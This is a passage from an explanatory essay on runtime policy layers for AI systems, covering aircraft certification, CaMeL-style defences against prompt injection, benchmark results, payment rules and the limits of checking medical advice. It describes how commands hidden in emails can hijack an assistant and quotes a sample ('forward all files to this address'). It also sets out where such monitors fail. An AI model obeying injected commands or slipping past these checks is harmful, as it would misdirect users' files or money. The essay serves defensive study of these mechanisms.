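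Aviation authorities have a particular reason to be interested in such layers. According to Cofer, the software standard for aircraft requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers can trace a short switching rule to its requirements, but they cannot do this for a network's weights. In a 2026 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues considered a hypothetical network with nearly the same task as TaxiNet and concluded that existing certification standards may not be adequate for it. The report does not represent FAA policy.

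### A policy engine around a language model

An assistant that can send email and pay bills has to read text written by strangers. A language model receives that text in the same stream as the user's instructions, so it may obey a command hidden in an email, such as "forward all files to this address". This attack is called prompt injection. Training a model to recognise such commands helps with those that resemble its training examples, but attackers can keep searching for wording that doesn't. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is therefore not good enough.

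Security engineers have an older answer, the reference monitor, which decides whether each action is allowed. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* traces it to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three conditions: nobody can tamper with the monitor, every action passes through it, and it is small enough to verify completely. Under this design, a language model only proposes actions. A small policy engine outside the model checks each one against written rules and refuses any that break them.

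Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a version of this idea called CaMeL in 2025. Willison explains it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
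3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an email and is therefore untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the address against the user's policy. If it is unknown, the user has to approve the message.

A command hidden in the email cannot change the program, because the planning model never reads the email. At most, the command can change the address, and the rule in step 5 covers that. The interpreter ignores the command's wording, so it treats an attack in a new language or style the same as a familiar one.

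According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), systems of this kind can guarantee that every action either complies with the policy or waits for a person's approval, as long as the data are labeled correctly and the policy is correct. The guarantee also requires trusting the user, the planning model and the tools. If an unusual request leads the planning model to write the wrong program, the interpreter will still run it as long as each step is permitted.

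Researchers disagree about how much engineers can prove before a program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python and inherit features that make them hard to analyse in advance. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues nevertheless built a checker that examines every path through a program before any tool runs. It could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. Most of the other six depend on facts unknown before the program runs, such as who can read a shared file when the program reaches it.

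### Tasks completed with and without the layer

According to Kolluri and colleagues, rule-based defences such as CaMeL have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. In a separate test that shows where tasks get stuck, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks.

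| Result with CaMeL | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed | 49 |
| Permitted, but the program did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Blocked both by CaMeL and by the new checker | 17 |
| Completed with the new checker but not with CaMeL | 9 |

The test did not include the same model without a defence, so we cannot tell how many of the 48 unfinished tasks it would have completed. The planning model wrote the 22 faulty programs, and a stronger model would probably write fewer. The rules blocked 17 tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks but none of the travel tasks.

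Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons put the rules at an unfair disadvantage, because the defended assistant has to finish without help while the undefended one takes consequential actions that would need the user's approval in a real product. When the researchers counted approvals, even a basic rule-based layer cut them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. A planning model that took the rules into account did even better.

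That model can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who approves a malicious email without reading it properly removes the protection from all ten actions. Asking for approval too often is also risky because, as Willison notes, tired users start agreeing to everything.

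### The right account and the wrong amount

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the $84.50 electricity bill in their inbox. The electricity company is on the user's list of approved payees. The table shows what happens to four possible payments as the user adds rules.

| Rules in force | $84.50 to an unknown account | $8,450 to the company | $184.50 to the company | $84.50 to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
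| The payee must be on the list | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The amount must also be $200 or less | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The amount must also come from the user, not from an email | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The list stops a thief from redirecting the money, whatever the email contains. It doesn't stop the assistant from misreading the bill, because it allows a payment of any amount to an approved payee. A $200 limit reduces the possible loss but doesn't make the amount correct. The last rule blocks every payment based on a misreading, but it also blocks the correct payment until the user types in the amount, so the assistant saves them little work. Nikolaou and colleagues give a similarly strict rule as an example for money transfers.

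Only someone who already knew the right amount could write a rule that allowed exactly $84.50. Another program might supply the amount, for instance by fetching the bill from the company's own records, but then the assistant would not need to read the email.

CaMeL also cannot detect that a necessary action never took place, because it checks each action as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an assistant that handles computer-security alerts, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on", and seven plans that each broke a rule. Their checker, which examines the whole plan, caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL could not easily express, so the result shows that the two systems can check different kinds of rules, not how often such failures occur.

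### Three conditions for a guarantee

The aircraft and the assistant are very different systems, but the same argument protects both. Call a situation recoverable if the fallback, started from there, avoids the bad outcome. The layer lets the model act only if every situation it could bring about before the next check is also recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable situation is then still in one at the next check, and at every check after that, so it never reaches the bad outcome. The argument makes no assumption about the model's accuracy on any distribution. It does need three things:

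- Someone can state the bad outcome as a rule that a program can check.
- The check does not depend on the model's own perception.
- A safe fallback is within reach whenever the layer lets the model act.

Medical advice meets them only in part.

| Condition | Aircraft | Payment | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable rule | Stay within 8 metres of the centreline | Pay only approved accounts | Possible for details such as a maximum dose |
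| Independent facts | GPS and acceleration | The user's list and the interpreter's record | Often only the patient's own words, which a model has to interpret |
| Safe fallback | Brake, at a low enough speed | Do not pay | Refusing or referring can delay urgent care |

A program can block a recommendation to take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, because the usual adult maximum is 4. It can do this reliably if the assistant has to enter each dose in a form, where the program can read the number directly. But 3 grams may be too much for a patient with liver disease, and the program can account for that only if the patient mentioned the disease and the model recorded it.

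No similar rule can establish that chest pain after a meal is only indigestion. A second language model could give an opinion, but it may make the same mistake as the first. There is also no fallback that suits everyone. "See a doctor this week" is sensible advice for most people with heartburn but dangerous for someone having a heart attack. Telling everyone to call an ambulance would be safer for that person but would soon overwhelm the ambulance service, much as Waymo's cars overwhelmed their remote staff. Developers can therefore guarantee that an assistant never recommends more than a listed dose, but not that its advice is good.

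### One layer or several

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it, because the facts needed for different checks become available at different times. For example, their care robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets off, one layer checks that the plan follows the carer's instructions and the home's rules. A second layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because current sensor data, which was not available when the first layer checked the plan, shows that a clinical procedure is taking place there. While the robot moves, a third layer controls how it carries out the plan, including its speed in a dim corridor.

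Each layer comes with a probability that it does its job, and a simple bound combines them:

probability that all three work ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each is 99%, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the layers' failures are not independent. As with guard models, though, figures measured before a shift may not hold after it. According to Bensalem and colleagues, keeping such guarantees valid as conditions drift is an unsolved problem.

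Their timing argument is convincing for robots. It matters less for an assistant that only pays bills, because such an assistant has no moving body for a third layer to control. The argument also depends partly on how they define a layer, since they count one component that checks at three different times as three layers.

The Next Web's article is more optimistic about a single policy engine because it gives the engine a smaller job. It argues that even if a model behaved perfectly, an auditor could not learn from it who used it, with which data and under whose policy, so companies need an outside layer to enforce permissions and keep records. The article accepts that this does not make the model safe. The argument is sound for permissions and records, and shifts in the model's inputs hardly affect it. The engine can do this job correctly and still approve sending a patient a message that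 contains bad advice.

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, wants the layer to be outside the developer's control as well as outside the model. He compares a company that oversees its own AI to a football team that referees its own match. Under his proposal, an outside layer would judge the system's behaviour as it runs, and others could inspect the layer's decisions. This would address a conflict of interest that CaMeL does not address, since the company that develops a model can also write the rules for its policy engine. However, independence would not help the layer recognise bad medical advice.

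A layer that could check such advice would need much of the model's medical knowledge, which would make it far too large for the complete verification that the 1972 study required. Cofer raises the same difficulty for aircraft when he asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups simpler than the network they protect. They could do so for keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline. His team's next project was collision avoidance, where any guarantee has to include assumptions about what the pilots of other aircraft will do.
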